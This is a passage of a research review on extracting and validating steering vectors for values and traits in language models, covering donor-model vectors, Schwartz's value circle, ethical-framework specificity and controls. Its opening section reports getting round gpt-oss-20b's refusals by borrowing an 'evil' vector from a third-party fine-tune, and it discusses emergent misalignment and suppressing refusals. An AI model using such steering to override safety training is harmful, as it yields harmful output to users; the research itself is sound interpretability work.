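A donor can also be a fine-tuned version of the model under study. In their map of 53 traits, Zeng and colleagues could not extract "evil" from gpt-oss-20b because the model refused every request for positive examples. They instead used a publicly available third-party fine-tune of the same model. Its answers had an average evil score of 55.6 out of 100 under the positive instructions and 3.8 under the negative ones, a large enough gap to extract the vector with the usual difference in means.

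Adding this vector to the original gpt-oss-20b raised the average evil score to as much as 61.6, with a standard deviation of 44.4. If every answer had scored either 0 or 100, the standard deviation at that average would have been 48.6, so most answers must have been near one extreme or the other. Many answers seem to have been strongly evil and the rest hardly evil at all, rather than all being moderately evil.

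Refusals account for at least some of the low scores. gpt-oss-20b writes out a chain of thought before it answers, and Zeng and colleagues found the remaining refusals there. The model would start reasoning towards harmful content, write that it was doing so, and return to text that followed its safety policy. OpenAI trained the model to consult such policies in its reasoning, which fits this pattern. The pattern also resembles the recoveries McKenzie and colleagues saw when they steered Llama-3.3-70B towards irrelevant subjects.

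This result shows that a model can be steered toward a trait even when the positive set is empty, but it is weaker evidence about what the vector represents. Zeng and colleagues did not steer with random vectors or vectors computed from shuffled labels, so they cannot say how much of the effect was specific to this direction. The score of 61.6 is also the highest from several layers and strengths, a choice that favours results that were high by chance, and gpt-oss-20b judged its own answers. They do not claim that the vector is the model's only direction for evil, or a complete one.

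### Whose vector is it?

The main objection to borrowing a vector is that it may describe the donor model rather than the model being studied. A base model's Power vector reflects how that model continues text about domineering characters, and the chat model may now represent Power differently. The doubt is greater for a variant like the one in the gpt-oss-20b case, because someone changed the behaviour that the vector is meant to measure. Some researchers instead suppress refusals within a model before measuring it, but the vector may then describe the altered model.

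The difference in means removes part of this problem. Suppose that fine-tuning the donor shifted all its activations by the same amount, s. The shift appears in both averages and cancels:

(mean of positive set + s) − (mean of negative set + s) = v

Only changes that affect the positive and negative answers differently remain in the vector. The cancellation requires both sets of activations to come from the donor. The original model readily supplies the negative set, but subtracting it from the donor's positive set would give v + s, which contains every general difference between the two models.

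That general difference can strongly affect behaviour. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) describes subtracting the average activation of the base model Llama-3.1-8B from that of a version fine-tuned on example answers, using the same prompts for both. Adding the resulting vector to the base model raised the rate at which it followed a cue in the prompt from 0.18 to almost 0.9, while a random vector of similar length had no effect. A mixed Power vector could therefore change a model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to Power.

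The damage may be smaller for closely related models. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) compared a vector built entirely from one fine-tuned model's activations with a mixed vector, which took the activations for one set of responses from the same model after DPO. The two vectors had cosine similarities of 0.89 to 0.96, but steering with the mixed one produced the target behaviour in 19 per cent of responses, compared with 29 per cent for the unmixed one.

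It is harder to tell whether fine-tuning created the donor's direction or made more use of an existing one. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied models that become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice in one area. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read identical responses after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful, and extracted a small set of directions from the differences. When these directions were added to the model, which had not been trained on bad advice, up to 45 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Blocking them during training on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 28 per cent to none, but also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on.

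This makes it more plausible that gpt-oss-20b already had the direction its variant used. But Nadaf tested only one model, from another family, and it had already been post-trained when he started, so his results do not show whether the directions came from pretraining.

A transfer test can show that a borrowed vector changes the recipient's behaviour in the intended way and, with random vectors of equal length as controls, that the effect depends on the vector's direction. It cannot show that the recipient would compute the same direction itself, because a model can respond to a direction quite different from its own. For example, Du and colleagues found that the refusal directions of the base and Instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B had very low cosine similarity, yet they report that refusal directions from Instruct models work in base models.

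A failed transfer is just as easy to misread. The base model's refusal direction barely affected the Instruct version, even though the Instruct version's own refusal direction made it refuse every harmless prompt. Similarly, a borrowed Power vector may do nothing in a chat model because the model represents Power along another direction, because the steering strength is wrong for that model, or because the model refuses whenever the vector pushes it towards Power.

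A more informative test is to compare the borrowed vector with one extracted from the recipient. This should be possible for "evil" in gpt-oss-20b, because Wu and Henriksson extracted a vector directly from that model, which Zeng and colleagues had found intractable. If the two vectors had a high cosine similarity and similar effects on the same questions, that would suggest that the variant's vector also describes the original model. A low cosine similarity would be harder to interpret, because the two studies used different prompts, which can recover different kinds of evil even from a single model.

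If the recipient model never expresses a value, it has no vector of its own to compare with the borrowed one. A researcher can still estimate how much borrowing distorts a vector by using traits that both models express freely. If the base model's vectors for humour and exaggeration have cosines near 0.9 with the chat model's, a borrowed Power vector becomes more credible. But the estimate will probably be too favourable, because post-training is likely to have changed the values that developers discourage more than it changed humour.

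## Testing whether a recovered vector represents the value

A researcher who has obtained a Power vector still has to test whether it represents Power. Researchers usually check whether the vector's direction separates new texts that express the value from texts that don't, and whether adding the vector changes what the model writes. A vector can pass both checks, only the first, only the second, or neither.

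| | Steering changes behaviour | Steering does not change behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Vector found | The direction affects behaviour, perhaps through something other than the value | The activations carry information about the value, or something correlated with it, but this direction does not control the answers |
| No vector found | A vector from another source works, so the extraction missed a direction that matters | These prompts and tests failed, which is little evidence about the value |

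Failing both checks does not show that the value is absent, because refusals can easily cause that result. When Zeng and colleagues asked gpt-oss-20b to write positive examples of "evil", it refused. If they had stopped there, "evil" would have stayed in the bottom right cell, but they borrowed a vector from a fine-tuned variant, which moved it to the bottom left.

A vector can also steer a model even when its top tokens look meaningless. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes vectors that make a model perform a task with more than 90 per cent accuracy but produce nothing coherent when converted into output tokens. The odd fragments among the top tokens for Jin's Power vector are therefore weak evidence against it.

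Classifier directions often fall in the top right cell. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports directions for several ethical theories, but steering with them did not change the models' accuracy on ethical questions, and the classifiers relied partly on surface wording. In a medical example from *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), the classifier's confidence about a case did not correlate with the effect of steering on it (r = −0.002). *Representation Without Control* (2026) warns that a model may encode a variable without using it to choose. Steering may also fail because the researcher used the wrong direction. Sadeghi and Becker found that, at a fixed level of side effects, the direction that best detects a concept is not the one that best steers it.

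The top left cell shows the result researchers hope for, which is also the easiest to overinterpret. A "Power" vector that makes a model sound more power-hungry may do so by making it generally more assertive, more obedient to instructions or more likely to choose a particular answer letter. To rule these out, researchers need tests that measure more than the target value.

### Comparing vectors with Schwartz's circle

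If value vectors represent values as people understand them, the vectors for Power and Achievement should be similar, and those for Power and Universalism should point in roughly opposite directions. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian et al., 2026) tested this with Schwartz's 19 refined values plus one for objectivity.

The researchers assembled 26,428 questions, each with one answer that expresses a value and one neutral answer. About 97 per cent came from a collection of human-written arguments that annotators had labelled with values, and a language model wrote the neutral answers for these. The researchers checked 100 generated answers and judged 89 valid. Most of the others either expressed the value or were too similar to the answer that did. The main experiment used a sample of 200 pairs per value. The models under study only read the answers.

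Before comparing the 20 vectors, the researchers subtracted their average from each one. This step, called mean-centring, removes what the vectors have in common. It matters here because people wrote most of the positive answers and a model wrote most of the neutral ones, so every vector probably contains some of the difference between human and model writing.

They then computed the cosine for each of the 190 pairs of values and compared it with the cosine the circle predicts. With 20 values, each step around the circle is 18°, so neighbours should have a cosine of 0.95, values five steps apart a cosine of 0, and opposite values a cosine of −1. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the measured cosines were in exactly the predicted order. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B. The last column shows how much steering raised the share of two-option questions on which the base model chose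 the answer expressing the value.

| Method | Correlation, base | Correlation, instruction-tuned | Gain in accuracy, base (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-feature steering | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 0.20 | 9.4 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 0.21 | 9.7 |
| BiPO | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 |
| OPT | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 |
| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | −0.06 | 5.5 |
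| No steering (average activations) | 0.22 | 0.13 | – |

The top four methods start from differences between positive and negative activations. Sparse-feature steering computes the difference in sparse autoencoder features, SphericalSteer rotates the activation, and ODESteer moves it along a curved path. BiPO, OPT and COLD-Steer instead search for any change to the activations that makes the model favour the right answer. OPT's vectors steered Qwen almost as well as those from sparse features, but their arrangement bore little resemblance to Schwartz's circle. This is good evidence that a vector can produce the right answers without representing how the value relates to others.

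The methods were less evenly matched in Llama-3.1-8B, where the three optimised methods gained only 6.0 to 7.5 points, while all the difference-based methods except ODESteer gained 17.6 to 19.9. The claim that optimised vectors steer equally well therefore depends on the Qwen results.

A correlation of 0.51 is substantial, but part of it may come from the data. Annotators could label one argument with several values and probably often chose neighbouring ones, so the vectors for neighbouring values could be similar because they come from similar texts. Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the analysis on a sample in which about half of the arguments had a single label. In Qwen, the correlation fell to 0.31 for sparse features and 0.32 for contrastive activation addition. The correlation for average activations also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12, so the change of sample may explain some of the drop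 in the other two. Using new examples or paraphrasing all the texts made little difference to contrastive activation addition.

The published p-values, some below 10⁻¹³, were calculated as if the 190 cosines were independent, although they come from only 20 vectors. Randomly reassigning the values to positions on the circle would give a fairer test. Small differences between methods are also hard to interpret, because the result for contrastive activation addition in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.37 in one comparison and 0.50 in another.

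### Effects on the other values

Abootorabi and colleagues also steered towards each value and measured the change in accuracy on the other 19. According to the circle, steering towards Power should help on Achievement questions and hurt on Universalism questions. Some vectors have large effects on everything, and some values are easy to raise with any vector, so they subtracted each vector's average effect and each value's average change from the 380 results. They then averaged the remainders for each distance between values on the circle.

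With difference-based methods, the steering effect generally weakened with distance, as the theory predicts. On a scale where 1 means that the effect falls at every step, these methods scored 0.33 to 0.83 in Qwen and 0.43 to 0.99 in Llama. The optimised methods scored 0.08 to 0.20 in Qwen and below zero in Llama. These results are stronger evidence than the cosines because they measure the models' choices. But steering could also carry over to neighbouring values because some arguments have several labels. Each value also had only 20 test questions, so each result can change only in steps of five points.

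Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that a method's match with the circle predicts these side effects better than its accuracy on the target value does. The correlations were 0.84 and 0.78 across 14 combinations of method and model, which are too few to show that the correlations differ.

### The drop after instruction tuning

Every method matched the circle less well in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3.5-9B than in the base version. Instruction-tuned models refuse more, but the correlations alone cannot establish that refusal caused the difference. The design makes this explanation less likely, because both versions read the same supplied answers and the positive sets therefore contained no refusals. Mean-centring would also have removed any refusal component that was equal in all 20 vectors.

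The average activations, which involve no steering or subtraction of neutral answers, lost 44 per cent of their correlation, compared with 36 per cent for sparse features and 49 per cent for contrastive activation addition. The researchers took the averages from multiple-choice prompts, a format in which Epifantsev and colleagues found very little refusal. Instruction tuning therefore seems to have changed the model's representation of these texts more broadly.

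Refusal could still contribute if the model's activations move towards refusal while it reads certain answers, but this could raise or lower the correlation. For example, if reading about Power moved the activations towards refusal and reading about Benevolence moved them away, the two vectors would point further apart, as the circle predicts, and refusal would make the geometry look better.

A researcher could test the explanation by subtracting a refusal direction from the 20 instruction-tuned vectors and recomputing the correlation. If the correlation for contrastive activation addition returned to nearly 0.46, refusal would be a good explanation. The comparison should also include more models, because it covers only one pair.

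### Rival ethical frameworks

A more demanding test compares a vector with one built the same way to represent a rival value or framework. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026) did this for Kantian deontology, in which an act's rightness depends on the rule behind it, and act utilitarianism, in which it depends on how much welfare results.

They gave three models moral dilemmas under a neutral instruction to decide and explain, and again under an instruction that defined one framework and asked the model to apply it. The difference in activations at the last token of the prompt, averaged over dilemmas, is the framework's vector. They then steered the models on new dilemmas, and a judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for Kantian reasoning and for utilitarian reasoning. The quantity of interest is

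specificity = target's score with its own vector − target's score with the rival's vector

averaged over the two frameworks. If the Kantian vector raises the Kantian score by 0.3 and the utilitarian vector raises it by 0.3 too, the specificity for the Kantian framework is zero, although a comparison with unsteered answers would look like success. Xu and Sun set 1/12, or about 0.083, as the smallest useful specificity. The table gives their results over 32 dilemmas, with the same measure for instructions that name the framework.

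| Model | Specificity of instructions | Specificity of vectors | Upper bound for vectors | Identical answers from both vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.81 | 0.021 | 0.035 | 5% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.90 | 0.012 | 0.028 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.97 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 33% |

In one dilemma, a teacher who suspects a student of cheating can follow school policy or fake evidence. OLMo's ordinary answer scored 0.83 for both Kantian and utilitarian reasoning, and adding either vector left both scores unchanged. When OLMo was told to reason as a Kantian, its answer scored 1 for Kantian reasoning and 0 for utilitarian reasoning.

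This example also shows a weakness of the main experiment, in which the vectors had very little effect. They were at most half as long as the shift the instruction caused. In Qwen, most of the answers that were identical under both vectors also matched the unsteered answer. The vectors were therefore interchangeable partly because neither changed much.

Xu and Sun's stronger tests help answer this objection. The ethical vectors' specificity was still only 0.02 to 0.03 at the full length of the natural shift. At twice that length it was 0.05 to 0.14, but the vector that reached 0.14 also damaged the text. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, built in much the same way, reached 0.22 to 0.28 at twice their natural length. The test can therefore detect a specific vector, and the ethical vectors failed it at strengths that worked for tone. A second judge agreed only weakly with the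 first on the Kantian scores, but its scores led to the same conclusions.

The geometry explains the result. We can write the two vectors as

Kantian = s + d, utilitarian = s − d

where s is what they share and d is what separates them. Their cosine was 0.85 to 0.90, so d accounts for only 5 to 8 per cent of each vector's squared length. A vector named after one framework may thus mostly carry general moral language. Xu and Sun think that s is broader still, a request to apply some framework, because it resembles the shift caused by an instruction to use an unnamed ethical framework. The shared part of an economic and a legal perspective also had a cosine of about 0.7 with it. This resembles the compliance component that Han and colleagues found in their prompted vectors.

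The result is compatible with the orderly circle that Abootorabi and colleagues recovered. Mean-centring removes the shared component s before the comparison, so 20 vectors could form a good circle even if s made up most of each one. But s is still present when a researcher steers with the original vectors. Abootorabi and colleagues also extracted their vectors from answers instead of instructions, so those vectors may contain less of a request.

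Steering with d alone partly solves this problem. At higher strengths, it recovered between a quarter and two fifths of the effect of instructions without damaging the text too much. For values, a researcher could subtract the average of the ten value vectors from each one before steering, as well as before comparing them.

### Two vectors with the same effect

More than one vector may pass these tests. Suppose the residual stream has three numbers and later layers ignore the third. The vectors (3, 1, 5) and (3, 1, −5) then have exactly the same effect on the output, although their cosine similarity is −0.43. Nobody could tell from the model's behaviour which one is the Power vector.

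Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a general form of this argument. For a small push, the change in the output scores is approximately αJv, where the matrix J describes how strongly each number in the residual stream affects each score. If there is a direction v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv

and any multiple of v₀ can be added to v without changing the output. The vector is "non-identifiable", meaning that behaviour cannot determine it uniquely. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but J changes from prompt to prompt, so a direction that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another.

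Their experiments give weaker support than the algebra does. They extracted vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness, in two models. Adding random perpendicular vectors mostly had a negligible effect on the trait scores. But in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, adding a perpendicular vector of matched length changed the next-token scores 85 to 105 per cent as much as steering with the original vector did. Those directions affect the output, so they are not examples of v₀. The experiment shows that many directions have little effect on a particular trait score, which is less surprising.

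Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared the difference in means with the main axis along which the activations vary. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the steered answers had similar trait scores. Similar scores could mean that the vectors worked equally well, or that neither had much effect. Moskvoretskii and colleagues' three "evil" vectors are a clearer case, because all three raised the evil score.

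Non-identifiability is a bigger problem for measuring what a text expresses than for steering. In the example, (3, 1, 5) and (3, 1, −5) steer identically, but a text at (2, 4, 2) scores 20 on the first and 0 on the second. Steering well is therefore no reason to trust a vector's scores, and researchers should test them separately on texts that people have labelled.

### What a study should report

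Every study should report refusal rates separately for the positive and negative sets and for each steering strength. A study that extracts vectors from supplied text has no refused answers to count in its sets, but the model can still refuse during steering. Xu and Sun found that steering did not change the number of refusals in their main experiment, so refusals are unlikely to explain their result.

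Random vectors are the most common control, but they are easy to outperform. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compared an anti-sycophancy vector in Qwen3-14B with 320 random directions and 320 shuffled ones. They made each shuffled direction by randomly reversing the sign of each contrastive pair's difference before averaging. They set each direction's strength so that all of them changed the model's predictions on neutral text by about the same amount, since vectors of equal length can disrupt a model to different degrees. No random direction matched the real vector's effect, but four shuffled ones exceeded it.

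Shuffling did not remove the real direction. A quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real vector, and the four that outperformed it all had cosines above 0.8. If the paired differences all lie near one line, their average stays near that line after sign flips, and rescaling restores its length. The overlap is largest when the differences agree closely, which *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* links to successful steering. Shuffled controls may therefore be least informative for the vectors that steer best. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting each shuffled vector's cosine with the real one. Averaging the effects of many shuffles would hide the problem, because positive and negative overlaps cancel.

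Vectors for other concepts are a stricter control than random directions. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, a task vector in Qwen had an effect of 0.54, compared with 0.18 for a random direction, but three vectors with other meaningful structure had effects of 0.61 to 0.67. The task vector would have looked specific if the only control had been a random direction.

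A study of values should include opposed values, such as Power and Benevolence. Adding the Power vector should raise the Power score and lower the Benevolence score, and adding the Benevolence vector should do the reverse. If both vectors raise both scores, they probably represent something more general than either value. Refusals can also make Power and Benevolence look opposed, so the study should also include a value similar to Power, such as Achievement. If the Power and Achievement vectors have the same effects on the Power and Achievement scores, both vectors may represent ambition in general.

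The researcher should also extract the vector by a second method with different weaknesses, for example from supplied text if the first method used unprompted answers. Han and colleagues found that the part shared by their intrinsic and prompted vectors arranged the ten values much as Schwartz does, but the differences between the vectors did not. The shared part may therefore be a better estimate of the value than either vector alone. A difference between the two vectors is harder to interpret, because quite different vectors can steer equally well.

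Finally, the test tasks should differ from the extraction data in format as well as content. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, extracted vectors from questions about social norms in which A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". They then gave the letters new meanings and steered with the same vectors. On average over four models, the vectors still pushed towards the original letters, by 3.0 to 4.1 units of log-probability. They pushed towards the intended meaning by −1.0 to 2.2 units. On another set of moral questions, the vectors followed the meaning more than the letter, so researchers cannot assume either result.

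To test a Power vector extracted from multiple-choice questions, researchers can swap the answer letters and then ask the model for written advice. If the vector raises the share of power-seeking options the model picks but leaves its advice unchanged, it may have captured only a way of answering multiple-choice questions.
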